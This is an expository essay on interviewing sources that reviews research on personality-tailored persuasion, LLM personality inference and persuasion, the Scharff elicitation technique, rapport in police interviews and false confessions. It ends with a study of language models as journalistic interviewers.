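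The opposite mistake does less harm. If he is gentle with someone who turns out to be hostile, he loses a few minutes and can still bring out the documents, so it makes sense to start gently when the signs are unclear. He can also ask what the matter is instead of guessing, as he did when the engineer first called. IJNet's guide to deep listening recommends summing up what the source seems to mean and feel. Even a wrong summary can help, because it gives the source a chance to say, "no, not that, but this".

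A correct reading of a source can also become wrong within minutes. The engineer might describe the launch calmly, then tense up when the reporter mentions her manager. Nieman Reports' *Seven Steps of Interviewing*, from a 2001 conference on narrative journalism, describes how a typical interview moves from introductions and a guarded period of adjustment to a moment of connection, and later to revelation. The first revelation is often useless for the story, but it shows that the source has begun to trust the reporter. The best quote may come after the reporter has put the notebook away and the source relaxes. The speaker advises bringing the notebook back out then, to remind the source that the reporter is still working. With the engineer, the reporter should also check that she still understands the terms.

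Spangher and colleagues allow for some change in the source. They ask the interviewer model to identify the source's persona again from the latest answer, and their simulated sources drop their persona's habits of speech as they become more comfortable. But a real source can become friendlier without becoming more candid, and Rao (2026), in *The Problem with Rapport in Interview-Based Studies*, criticises researchers for linking rapport so readily to open and honest answers.

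Many sources fit two rows of the table at once. A finance director who talks for five minutes without mentioning a number may be a poor explainer, may be avoiding the subject, or may just enjoy talking. The recommended responses conflict, because a poor explainer needs encouragement to keep going and a dominating talker needs steering. A small factual question can help the reporter tell them apart. If the reporter asks what the budget was in March and gets a figure, the earlier question was probably too broad. If the director drifts off again, the reporter can ask once more and see whether the director keeps drifting away from the same subject. Short answers are just as ambiguous. Spangher and colleagues treat them as a sign of avoidance, but The Write Life's "Yep-Noper" is often a business owner who isn't used to the press and is trying to guess what the writer wants to hear.

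Validation can go wrong because people hear it as agreement. "I see why you made that choice" might encourage the manager to explain the cancelled tests, but it might also suggest that the story will defend the decision. "We can work together," which Spangher and colleagues also suggest for defensive sources, is worse because the reporter and the manager don't want the same thing, and a manager who believes they do may feel cheated when the story appears. Even King briefly adopted Kelly's description of the accusations by asking about "the lies."

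An interviewer can understand a view without endorsing it. In an interview with the Reuters Institute, a journalist who teaches deep listening recalls talking to enthusiastic Trump supporters and raising the way Trump had spoken about women. One supporter was surprised that the journalist was genuinely curious and accepted her right to her opinion. For the manager, a safer line would be, "I'd like to understand what you were weighing up when you cancelled the tests." This shows interest in the manager's reasons without endorsing them.

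Flattery causes a different problem, because it gives a source who enjoys admiration a reason to boast. In Spangher and colleagues' example of a dominating source, the source explains high costs by saying "at my suggestion we brought in the best experts worldwide". The reporter learns that the experts were expensive, but may also pick up an exaggeration about who chose them. Admiration can also take up the interviewer's time. In *A Review of Interviewing, by Gail Sedorkin and Judy McGregor*, Ball remembers her first interview, with a famous author who arrived more than an hour late. She fawned over the author, showed off how well she knew the books, and came away with copy "devoid of detail".

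Some sources take over an interview without encouragement. In one of Sedorkin's first interviews, a forceful businessman decided she was taking too long over her questions and began dictating the story to her, including the punctuation. With someone like that, or with the consultant, the reporter can show respect by asking a question that takes expertise to answer, such as which expert's fee rose the most and why. He can then check the answer against the contracts.

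## How far tailoring to personality works

The advice to match the approach to the person depends on three claims: that people differ in stable ways that change what persuades them, that an interviewer can spot those differences during a conversation, and that acting on them gets more out of a source than treating everyone with the same courtesy and preparation.

### Stable differences between people

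Psychologists usually describe personality with the *Big Five*, five traits that each range from low to high. Openness is curiosity and a taste for ideas and art. Conscientiousness is being organised and reliable, extraversion is being sociable and energetic, and agreeableness is being warm and cooperative. Neuroticism is a tendency to become anxious or upset, and psychologists call its low end emotional stability. They measure the traits with questionnaires in which people rate how well statements such as "is outgoing, sociable" describe them.

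The scores change little over time. For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) gave 297 people the same questionnaire twice, six to nine months apart, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of .88.

The eight interview personas mix personality traits with moods, skills and situations. The engineer may fit the anxious persona because of high neuroticism, or may be a calm person with a good reason to be frightened. The manager who is defensive about the cancelled tests may be charming about everything else. Someone who is clueless or a poor explainer on one subject may be neither on another. Evidence that personality traits are stable therefore doesn't show that the personas are stable too.

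Traits do seem to affect which messages people like. For *Personalized Persuasion*, Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012) wrote five advertisements for the same phone, each aimed at a different personality trait. The Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles* quotes the one for extraverts ("With XPhone, you'll always be where the excitement is") and the one for neurotic people ("Stay safe and secure with the XPhone"). The 324 participants rated how persuasive the advertisements were and whether they would buy the phone, and filled in a personality questionnaire. All five advertisements got higher ratings from people with the matching trait. Spangher and colleagues cite this experiment when they say that some people are easier to persuade than others, but it tested whether different people prefer different messages.

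Political advertisements show a similar pattern. For *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), researchers asked 440 people, and then another 804, to rate ten real advertisements that had run on Facebook. People found an advertisement more persuasive when its text more closely matched their own level of openness.

Matz and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write the advertisements, this time for an iPhone. With each standard deviation increase in extraversion, participants would pay about $33 more for the phone in the advertisement written for extraverts. This figure adjusts for what they would pay for the phone in the other advertisements. Advertisements written for agreeable people worked no better on agreeable people than on others. In a stricter version, where each participant saw only one phone advertisement, extraverts still rated the matching one higher, but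 the researchers could no longer detect an effect on what people would pay.

### Reading personality from a conversation

Advertising researchers can measure personality with a questionnaire, but a reporter has to judge the engineer's personality from what she says. Even people who know each other well do this imperfectly. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) pooled studies in which family, friends or strangers rated someone's personality, and found that friends' ratings agreed only moderately with people's ratings of themselves.

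Language models can sometimes come close to that after a short chat. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot either to work out the person's Big Five scores without letting them notice, to get to know them as if meeting for the first time, or simply to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then estimated each person's traits from the transcript. People found the covert assessment about as pleasant and natural as the getting-to-know-you chat.

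In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) used a more structured method. Their participants had 20 brief conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked questions such as where they would like to travel and how they had handled a recent mistake. The study had only 33 participants, so its figures are rough.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on transcripts of interviews with 555 American adults. The interviewers followed a script about recent emotional and social experiences and weren't trying to draw out personality. This is closer to a reporter's position, and the models did much worse.

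The last column of the table converts each correlation into how often the judge would correctly place someone above or below average on a trait, if scores follow a bell curve. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Material | Correlation with self-rating | Correct side of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | Their friendship | .39 to .51 | 63% to 67% |
| GPT-4, assessing personality | 15 messages | .44 on average | 65% |
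| GPT-4, getting acquainted | 15 messages | .22 on average | 57% |
| GPT-4, helpful assistant | 15 messages | .12 on average | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 guided chats | .38 to .58 | 62% to 70% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, the best of three models | Interview on another subject | .25 at most | 58% at most |

The models did well when they could ask about personality, but a reporter with half an hour to find out about cancelled tests can't spend it on questions such as where the engineer would like to travel. Models judge personality especially poorly from a short stretch of conversation. When Zhu and colleagues gave a model only about 100 tokens of a transcript (a token is a word or part of one), most of the correlations between its estimates and the speakers' personality scores were below .06. With 1,000 tokens, the highest correlation rose to about .22.

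Running a model several times won't expose its mistakes either. Zhu and colleagues found that a model gave almost the same trait scores on repeated runs, even though those scores agreed poorly with the questionnaire results. Asking participants whether a profile is accurate is also a poor check. In the Gemini study, they rated the chatbot's profile of them about as accurate as the questionnaire's, even on traits where the two gave clearly different scores.

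Some of the poor results may come from the questionnaire. The one Zhu and colleagues used is a rough measure, with only ten items, two per trait. Newer models may also do better than the ones in these studies. But none of the participants was being asked by a reporter about something that could get them fired, and fear of losing a job is easy to mistake for a personality trait.

### Tailored messages and good general ones

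Many experiments compare messages tailored to a person's personality with messages written for a different personality. Even if extraverts prefer the advertisement written for extraverts in such a comparison, one good general advertisement might work just as well for everyone. To find out whether a company needs separate advertisements for different personalities, researchers have to compare tailored messages with general ones.

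*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) is the largest review of this research. It pools 702 experiments with 206,482 participants on *motivational matching*, which means fitting a message to a person's goals, needs or values. For example, a charity might tell one volunteer about the people they will meet and another about the good they will do. On average, matching improved persuasion by .20 on the correlation scale. The gain was .30 compared with messages that went against the person's motives, but only .17 compared with generic ones.

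A gain of .17 is useful but modest. A person who received the matched message would be more persuaded than someone who received the generic one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if matching made no difference. Results varied so much that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a harmful effect of −.20 to a benefit above .50. When researchers had to infer a person's motives from something else, as an interviewer would, the average gain was .14.

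Tailoring can backfire if the guess about a person is wrong. In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) ran two experiments with American adults to separate the benefit of matching a message to a person's values from the harm of mismatching it. Appealing to liberals with conservative values did more harm than appealing to them with liberal values did good. They therefore suggest that a neutral message may sometimes be the better choice.

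Whether tailoring beats the general approach depends partly on how often the interviewer reads people correctly. Let *g* be the gain from a correct match, *l* the loss from a wrong one, and *p* the chance of reading the person correctly. Tailoring is better on average only if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, which means *p* must be greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). If the gain and the loss are equal, the interviewer has to be right more than half the time. If the loss is twice the gain, the interviewer has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. GPT-4 reached only about 65% when it could devote the whole conversation to personality. This calculation is a little too pessimistic, because many mistakes involve people close to the average, for whom the wrong message probably does less harm. An interviewer can also tailor only when the signs are strong and use the general approach with everyone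 else.

Even with accurate profiles, the gains over general messages are uneven. In their last experiment, Matz and colleagues used participants' questionnaire scores to have ChatGPT write an advertisement for each person's most pronounced trait. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome gave an average rating 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a general one, and they were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest that a trip offers more to tailor, since an advertisement can promise nightlife to one person and ruins to another. They had also tried giving ChatGPT the whole personality profile, but it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a message for a single person.

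Tailoring can also affect real purchases. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) reports that advertisements matched to people's extraversion or openness got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or general advertisements. Some of the difference may therefore come from avoiding mismatched ones.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by language models with ones written by human experts. When both wrote for people high in openness or neuroticism, participants chose the model's version 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. When both used general techniques, such as citing an authority or saying that many people agree, participants chose the model's version 59.1% of the time. The experiments used different advertisements and didn't directly compare tailored ones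 with general ones, but they suggest that the models' advantage came more from general persuasive writing than from tailoring to personality.

The most recent results are just as mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Appeals written for the reader's demographic group raised more money than general ones in only one of the studies. Appeals written for the wrong group did worse than general ones in both, perhaps because readers felt the message was meant for somebody else. Hofer, Haag and Islambouli (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, asked 90 people to rate messages of the kind a health app might send, with and without Big Five tailoring. People's ratings were more strongly linked to how many tailored messages they had seen overall than to whether a particular message was tailored. If that holds up, tailoring might matter more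 to a police officer who is in touch with an informant for months than to a reporter who has half an hour with a source.

### Tailoring in a live conversation

Two large studies let people talk with the persuader, and their results seem at first to contradict each other. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person faced either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, but nothing about personality.

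GPT-4 with this information was the most persuasive. It raised the odds that people would agree more with its side by 81% compared with a human opponent who had no information, with a margin of error from 26% to 161%. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by an estimated 22%, although that could have been chance. The information itself therefore increased GPT-4's odds by roughly half. Human opponents gained nothing measurable from the same facts, so the reporter might look up the engineer's age and education and be no better at talking to her.

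Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger set of experiments. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and measured how far the adults' opinions moved on a 100-point scale. They gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and some methods added nine demographic and political details. This table compares the benefit of that information with the benefits of other changes they tested.

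| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

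No method of personalisation added more than one point. Some psychological strategies did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens to people's experiences without judging them. The strategies that relied on facts also had a drawback, because the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

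The two studies' results may differ partly because the models could say different amounts. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so knowing something about the listener could help it choose which argument to make. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a conversation could run to ten turns, and one model made more than 25 factual claims when told to use information. A model that can try many arguments has less need to guess the best one. Chance may also have exaggerated the benefit in Salvi and colleagues' study, which was smaller. There, the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information was barely statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate is much more precise.

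The kind of information used for tailoring also matters, since a person's age, for example, is a poor guide to what they want. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues note that earlier reviews of matching messages to demographics or health beliefs mostly found effects below .10, about half the size of those for motives. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) acknowledge that they tested only one model and one way of prompting it when they found no benefit from demographic tailoring, and that other methods might succeed. Few researchers had tried by then, and only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* had explicitly personalised its messages.

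Hackenburg and colleagues' test of personalisation was also demanding, because even the models with no personal information could respond to what people told them. If someone objected to the cost of a policy, the model could talk about cost. The 0.43 points are what a profile added beyond that. The reporter can likewise listen to the engineer's objections, so a personality profile helps him only if it contains something he wouldn't learn by listening.

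### From persuasion to disclosure

Like most research on persuasion, these experiments didn't measure disclosure, so they don't show whether matching an interviewer's approach to a source's personality draws out more information.

The simulated news interview can't show whether tailoring works on real people either, because its rules reward an interviewer model for matching its approach to the persona, whether or not real people respond that way.

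A source who likes the interviewer's style will not necessarily reveal more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot asked people to give to charity while researchers varied how emotionally it spoke or what personality its language expressed. These changes affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

Giving people more facts was the best general method in the political experiments, but it probably won't transfer to interviews, because it works when people know less than the persuader. The engineer knows far more about the cancelled tests than the reporter does, and her reasons for keeping quiet are personal. That could make tailoring more valuable with her than in a debate about school uniforms, but it could also mean that the useful differences between sources have little to do with personality.

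A direct test would give participants facts to protect and something real to lose by revealing them, as the gang experiment by Neequaye and colleagues did with its prize. Researchers would measure everyone's personality beforehand, randomly assign each person to an interviewer who used a matched approach, a mismatched one or a good general one, and count the true, new facts that each interviewer obtained. Without the general approach for comparison, better results from the matched interviewers might only mean that the mismatched ones had annoyed people. In a further group, interviewers would judge personality for themselves, which would show how much of the benefit remains when they make mistakes.

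Until there are results like that, the reporter has better reason to adapt to the engineer's situation than to her personality. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found slightly larger effects when messages matched the circumstances (.22) than when they matched the person (.17), although many of those experiments created the circumstances in a laboratory. The reporter can also learn about her situation more reliably than her personality, by asking her, as he did before the interview. The worry she described then would be a good reason for caution even if she were a calm person.

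## Rapport and indirect questioning in police and intelligence interviews

Psychologists who study police and intelligence interviews have measured disclosure in experiments for more than a decade. The experiments compare ways of questioning people, not ways of matching their personalities. Many test the *Scharff technique*, named after Hanns Scharff (1907–1992), who interrogated captured Allied fighter pilots for the German air force in the Second World War.

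### Scharff's five tactics

Scharff planned his interrogations around the ways prisoners resisted him. As CREST explains, they said little, tried to work out what he wanted so they could withhold it, and saw no point in hiding what he already knew. He could exploit the last habit because a prisoner who thinks the interrogator already knows a fact may mention it freely, even if it is new to the interrogator.

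Psychologists divide Scharff's method into five tactics. Two of them are to stay friendly throughout and not to press for information. Scharff told stories that left gaps for the prisoner to fill. He told the Pentagon that a pilot would never answer a direct question about whether his plane carried bombs, but in ordinary conversation would "probably drop somewhere an indication that he did or he didn't".

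The third tactic is to appear to know everything already. The interviewer starts by telling the source in detail what he knows. A source who wants to seem cooperative then has to add something new. The source may also assume that the interviewer knows more than he has said. Announcing this knowledge first seems to weaken the effect. May and Granhag (2016), in *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information*, had some interviewers announce that they held "most of the most important information", while others just began telling it. In one experiment with 60 people, participants thought the interviewers who made no announcement knew more. In another with 60 people, participants searched less actively for gaps in those interviewers' knowledge.

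Next, the interviewer makes claims for the source to confirm or deny. Suppose the police know that a group plans to bomb one of two shopping centres. Asking "Which one is it?" would reveal that they don't know. If the interviewer says "So it's the one by the harbour" instead, the source only has to say yes, and may feel that agreeing with a statement is less of a betrayal than supplying the answer. Finally, the interviewer plays down any new information, because leaning forward and asking the source to repeat it would reveal what the interviewer was after.

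The reporter could do all of this with the engineer on Sunday. He could describe the launch form and its blank test date, remark that the last tests never took place, and change the subject as soon as she nodded, so that she might not notice she had confirmed his story.

### The standard experiment

Researchers give participants background on a group planning an attack and ask them to play a source who talks to a police contact. The source must say enough to get help from the police, for example to leave the country, but not too much, because the source also has ties to the group. *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects* (May, 2017) describes an experiment in which each of 93 participants had 24 pieces of information, 12 of which the interviewer already knew.

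Interviewers then question some sources with the Scharff technique and the others, usually, with the *direct approach*, a mixture of open and specific questions that the US Army tells its interrogators to start with. Coders who don't know the hypotheses count the new facts each source reveals. Afterwards the sources mark on one checklist what they think they revealed, and on another what they think the interviewer already knew. The researchers compare the two lists to see how much new information the sources believe they gave away. The sources also rate how hard it was to tell what the interviewer wanted.

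*Eliciting intelligence from sources* reports the first test, which used open questions alone and specific questions alone as comparisons. In *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz (2014) compared confirming claims with disconfirming ones. In *Eliciting human intelligence*, Oleszkiewicz (2016) ran one experiment by phone, one face to face in which sources could lie, and one in which sources differed in how willing they were and how much they knew. For *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman (2016) had participants work in groups of three before separate interviews.

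Two further studies tested professionals. In *Eliciting information from human sources*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017) recruited 64 Norwegian police handlers, the officers who deal with informants. Half learned the technique, and the other half questioned police trainees however they thought best. In a similar study, 37 Norwegian military intelligence officers each interviewed two students over an audio call. About half had 150 minutes of training beforehand, and the others had it afterwards.

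| Experiment | Size | New information | What sources thought they had revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eliciting intelligence from sources* | 93 sources | No difference | Less than people who faced specific questions thought, wrongly |
| May and colleagues | 90 sources | More with Scharff | Too little with Scharff, too much with direct questions |
| Oleszkiewicz, by phone | 60 sources | More with Scharff | Too little with Scharff, too much with direct questions |
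| Oleszkiewicz, face to face | 119 sources | More with Scharff if all claims were correct | Too little with Scharff, too much with direct questions |
| Oleszkiewicz, four kinds of source | 200 sources | More with Scharff, especially from less cooperative sources | Too little with Scharff |
| May | 93 sources | More with Scharff | Too little with Scharff, too much with direct questions |
| Granhag and colleagues | 180 sources | No difference | Too little with Scharff, too much with direct questions |
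| Oleszkiewicz and colleagues | 64 handlers | More with Scharff | About right with Scharff, too much with untrained handlers |
| Military officers | 37 officers | No clear difference | About right with Scharff, too much with untrained officers |

### New information

Most of the experiments favour the technique. Luke (2020) pooled this research in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique* and concluded that the technique does obtain more new information. May attributes the disappointing first test to interviewers mixing the opening story with the claims. In the next experiments, interviewers finished the story before making the claims.

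Experienced interviewers are harder to outperform than a script of direct questions, though. In the military study, each pair of students held 30 facts between them that the officer didn't know. Officers with the training obtained 9.8 of these on average and officers without it 8.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The untrained officers asked about 34 questions per interview, while the trained ones asked fewer than eight. The untrained officers also put more pressure on the students and showed more disappointment with their answers. This did no measurable harm to the relationship, as both groups of students were equally willing to talk again.

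Nobody has shown clearly which of the tactics get sources to share more. In May's experiment, interviewers obtained more information with the opening story followed by an open question than with an open question alone. The claims obtained more than specific questions did, but only when the claims came before the open question. Among the military officers, neither the amount of information they presented at the start nor the number of claims they made was related to how much they learned, but the study was too small to be conclusive.

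In the face-to-face experiment, making only correct claims obtained more information than either asking direct questions or mixing correct and incorrect claims. But a real interviewer choosing between two shopping centres doesn't know which claim is correct, so he will usually end up with a mix. May and colleagues similarly found that confirming claims hid the interviewer's aims better than disconfirming ones. Each wrong claim probably shows the source a gap in the interviewer's knowledge.

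### What sources notice

People who faced direct questions consistently overestimated how much they had revealed. Students interviewed by the untrained military officers revealed 4.2 new facts on average but believed they had revealed 7.3, perhaps because answering 34 questions made them feel they had said a great deal.

The technique's effect on these estimates is less consistent. In the laboratory, it usually led people to underestimate how much they had revealed. With the trained military officers, students revealed 4.9 new facts and estimated a close 5.4, and the police study had a similar result. So when professionals used the technique, it mostly kept people from overestimating, although 35% of the students who faced trained officers underestimated, compared with 13% of the others.

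After facing the technique, participants in the groups of three also overestimated how much their fellow members had revealed. A real source who made the same mistake could become more willing to talk, since they would see little point in protecting information they believed others had already shared.

The technique may also hide what the interviewer wants, but this is less certain. Participants in the first test found the interviewer's aims harder to read, but according to May, two of the following experiments found no difference from direct questions. Later laboratory tests found a difference again. In the military study, students rated how easy it was to understand what the officer wanted, and gave trained officers 4.0 out of 7 and untrained officers 5.3. Students questioned by trained officers were less confident about the officer's aims, but when asked to list them, they did as poorly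 as students questioned by untrained officers.

### Rapport in real interviews

All of these interviewers used several tactics together, so the experiments can't show what friendliness contributes by itself. Some of the best evidence on that comes from recordings of real interviews.

In *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013) observed 58 police interrogators with terrorist suspects, using a coding scheme called ORBIT (Observing Rapport-Based Interpersonal Techniques). The scheme draws on motivational interviewing, a counselling method based on empathy and respect for a person's right to make their own decisions. Surmon-Böhr, Alison and colleagues later applied ORBIT to 804 tapes of interviews with 75 terrorism suspects in the United Kingdom. Suspects were more engaged when interviewers used the counselling skills, and more engaged suspects gave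 more information. Behaviour that went against those skills was strongly linked to less engagement and less information. The researchers suggest that such behaviour provokes *reactance*, the urge to win back a threatened freedom. For example, a suspect who is ordered to talk may stay silent to show that he can.

These findings are valuable because the interrogators were questioning people with far more to lose than any student. But nobody randomly assigned suspects to kind or harsh interviewers, and it is easier to be kind to a cooperative suspect. May raises this problem about research on convicted offenders, in which people who confessed remember more humane interviews than people who denied the crime, because the humane treatment may have either led to the confession or followed it.

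*The impact of rapport on intelligence yield* examined 105 telephone calls between police handlers and their informants in one English force, measuring warmth separately from other parts of rapport. It counted every detail relevant to criminal intelligence and divided the handlers' remarks into three kinds: attention (listening, paraphrasing and probing), positivity (friendliness, humour and reassurance), and coordination (agreement and explaining what would happen next). Attention had a correlation of .83 with the number of details, compared with .21 for coordination and .19 for positivity. The result for positivity could have been due to chance.

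The .83 probably overstates how much attention achieves. An informant who says more gives the handler more to paraphrase and more chances to say "uh huh", and a longer call increases both the information obtained and the signs of attention. The calls involved only seven handlers and seven informants. But longer calls also gave handlers more time for friendly remarks, and those were only weakly associated with the yield. In an earlier study of 82 interviews with suspects in sexual offence cases, attention and coordination were also associated with the information obtained, but positivity wasn't.

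The researchers counted some acknowledgement statements as attention and others as positivity. "You sound upset" was attention, because the handler had noticed something about the informant, while "I can understand why you might feel nervous" was positivity. If the engineer's voice drops when she mentions her manager, the reporter may do better to remark on that than to express sympathy.

Reviewers agree that rapport helps, with some reservations. *Validity and effectiveness of interrogation techniques* (2024) pooled 60 studies and found that building relationships, presenting evidence and helping people remember improved the amount and accuracy of the information people gave. It found insufficient evidence for four other families of technique. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (HIG), a US government body that commissions research in this field, concluded that non-coercive, rapport-based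 methods are the most effective. The Méndez Principles, international guidance on interviewing, also favor this approach.

*Interviewing in virtual environments* lists experiments with witnesses in which rapport-building led to fuller and more accurate accounts, and others in which it made no difference. One reason may be that an interviewer can perform all the right behaviours without rapport developing. *Exploring the use of rapport in professional information-gathering contexts* (2021), a review of how researchers have studied rapport, notes that such behaviour "may or may not result in genuine mutual rapport". Rapport is also not enough by itself. A police handler in *Eliciting human intelligence: police source handlers’ perceptions and experiences of rapport* said an officer could have "all the rapport in the world" and still be unable to steer the conversation without knowing its purpose.

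### Why pressure produces false statements

In 1999 Victoria Banks got out of jail by saying she was pregnant. When a sheriff later came looking for the baby, she said she had miscarried. Officers then interrogated her estranged husband, Medell Banks, for several days, until he confessed that the baby had been born alive and was buried near his property. He went to prison, and doctors later found that she could not have been pregnant.

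*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) begins with this case and compares two broad styles of interviewing. An *accusatorial* interviewer assumes that the suspect is guilty and works towards a confession, for example by refusing to accept denials, inventing evidence or suggesting excuses for the crime. The best-known example is the Reid technique, which many US police officers learn. An *information-gathering* interviewer builds rapport, asks for a full account and then tests it against the evidence, as in the PEACE model used in the United Kingdom.

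The review covers 29 laboratory experiments, mostly with American college students, in which researchers accused people of wrongdoing and knew who was guilty. The accusatorial style multiplied the odds of a false confession by about 4.4 compared with information-gathering. If one innocent person in ten confessed in an information-gathering interview, about one in three would confess in an accusatorial one, with a wide margin of error from roughly one in six to more than half. The accusatorial style also seemed to obtain fewer true confessions, although that difference could have been chance.

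Some evidence suggests that studies with weaker results on false confessions went unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller. But the direction of the effect makes sense, because an interviewer who is sure of someone's guilt tends to push harder, and an innocent person has no true answer that would satisfy him. May describes how a suspect can give up on convincing the interviewer, decide to tell him what he wants to hear, and build the story from whatever the interviewer seems to know.

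Police can't count on spotting a false confession. In one experiment, researchers recorded prisoners giving a true confession and a made-up one, then showed the recordings to police officers and students. The officers were more confident than the students but no more accurate.

Interviewers can also apply pressure by sounding sympathetic. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* describes an analysis by Pearse and Gudjonsson of 18 serious criminal cases with disputed confessions. Besides intimidation and persistent challenges, they found manipulation, in which officers played down the suspect's responsibility, offered inducements and suggested what might have happened. In the experiments that Catlin and colleagues reviewed, playing down responsibility had about four times the odds of producing a false confession as information-gathering did.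 That estimate is shaky because much of it comes from indirect comparisons, but it is still a reason to be careful with sympathetic phrases. If the reporter tells the engineer, "Anyone would have signed if their manager had threatened them," he has suggested a threat that she never mentioned, and she may find it a comfortable explanation.

The Scharff technique carries a related risk, because its opening story and its claims tell the source what the interviewer believes. A source who wants to please the interviewer or end the conversation could simply agree. The military study acknowledges this danger but says that claims have not produced false information in the same researchers' experiments. This is only mildly reassuring, because the participants had the correct facts on paper in front of them.

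Interviewers who doubt a person's honesty can do the reverse. In the *strategic use of evidence*, they ask about facts they can already check, and show the evidence only afterwards. Because the person answers before seeing the evidence, a liar may contradict it and an innocent person can't use it in their account. May tested this with 88 people who had carried out a mock crime and then denied it. Two versions of the technique exposed more contradictions than showing the evidence at the start, but only one also obtained more new information. In that version, the interviewer presented the contradictions without judgement and let the suspect respond. So the reporter might ask the engineer's manager how the last tests went, then produce the launch form and give the manager a fair chance to explain the blank.

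### From role-play to a real source

Participants in the Scharff experiments risked almost nothing. In the military study, students could earn an extra 500 Norwegian kroner, about $55, for revealing neither too much nor too little. May argues that real sources would resist harder, and that a technique designed to get around resistance might therefore work even better on them. That is possible, but real sources also have more reason to suspect a friendly stranger's motives, and professionals in the two Norwegian studies obtained a smaller share of the information than interviewers in the laboratory had.

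All of these participants had also agreed to talk and had been told to reveal something, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a source who hasn't returned a call would respond. An interviewer needs accurate knowledge to seem well informed. In May's experiment the interviewer started with half of the facts, while the reporter has a single form. If the reporter stretches that form into a story about everything that went wrong, the engineer will notice the first mistake. If he does know a lot and tells her, she could repeat it to her manager.

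May says that interviewers must accept when people don't want to talk, and must not combine the technique with coercion. These rules protect the source's choice to take part, but they do less to protect her choice about whether to share each fact. That choice depends on what she thinks the interviewer already knows, and the technique works by changing that belief. The ethics of concealing one's aims are different for an officer trying to stop a bombing and a reporter with a payroll story. But the technique can still harm the engineer, because if she thinks the reporter already knew a detail that could identify her, she won't think to ask him to leave it out.

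Before the source hangs up, the reporter could read his notes back to her and tell her which facts were new to him. She might ask him to drop one. He would lose some of what he had gained from the technique, but she would know what she had told him.

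## Testing a language model as a journalist

The psychologists' experiments counted the new facts that a human interviewer obtained from someone playing a source. Spangher and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models playing both parts. The researchers also ran a simpler test, in which a model read real broadcast interviews and wrote the journalist's next question. They posted the study online in 2024 and published it in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

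### The interviews

The researchers started with 487,310 transcripts from National Public Radio (NPR), a US public broadcaster, and the news channel CNN. They dropped about 397,000 because more than two people spoke in the middle 70% of the transcript, and about 19,000 more because they were too short. They used Llama-3.1-70b, a model from Meta, to keep only informational interviews between two people and discard other material, such as game shows. That left 45,848 interviews. The transcripts don't mark who is interviewing whom, so the researchers assumed that the journalist was the speaker whose lines had more question marks. This rule was almost always right in the 50 interviews they checked by hand.

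In one of the interviews, the NPR host Tony Cox talks to Mable John, a 77-year-old singer who was the first female solo artist on Motown's Tamla label. She recalls her brother, a bigger star, warning that he would send her home if she wasn't good. "Obviously, you are good," says Cox. She is happy to talk about her long career, and Cox mostly has to choose which parts to ask about.

### Writing the next question

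In the next-question test, Llama-3.1-70b received an interview up to the point where the journalist was about to speak, and wrote a question. The researchers tried four prompts. The first only asked for the next question. The second, a *chain-of-thought* prompt, told the model to reason first about what the source had already said and what was left to ask. The other two supplied an outline of the interviewer's goals, one with chain-of-thought and one without.

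GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then judged whether each question resembled the one the journalist had asked. For comparison, a former professional journalist did the same task as the model.

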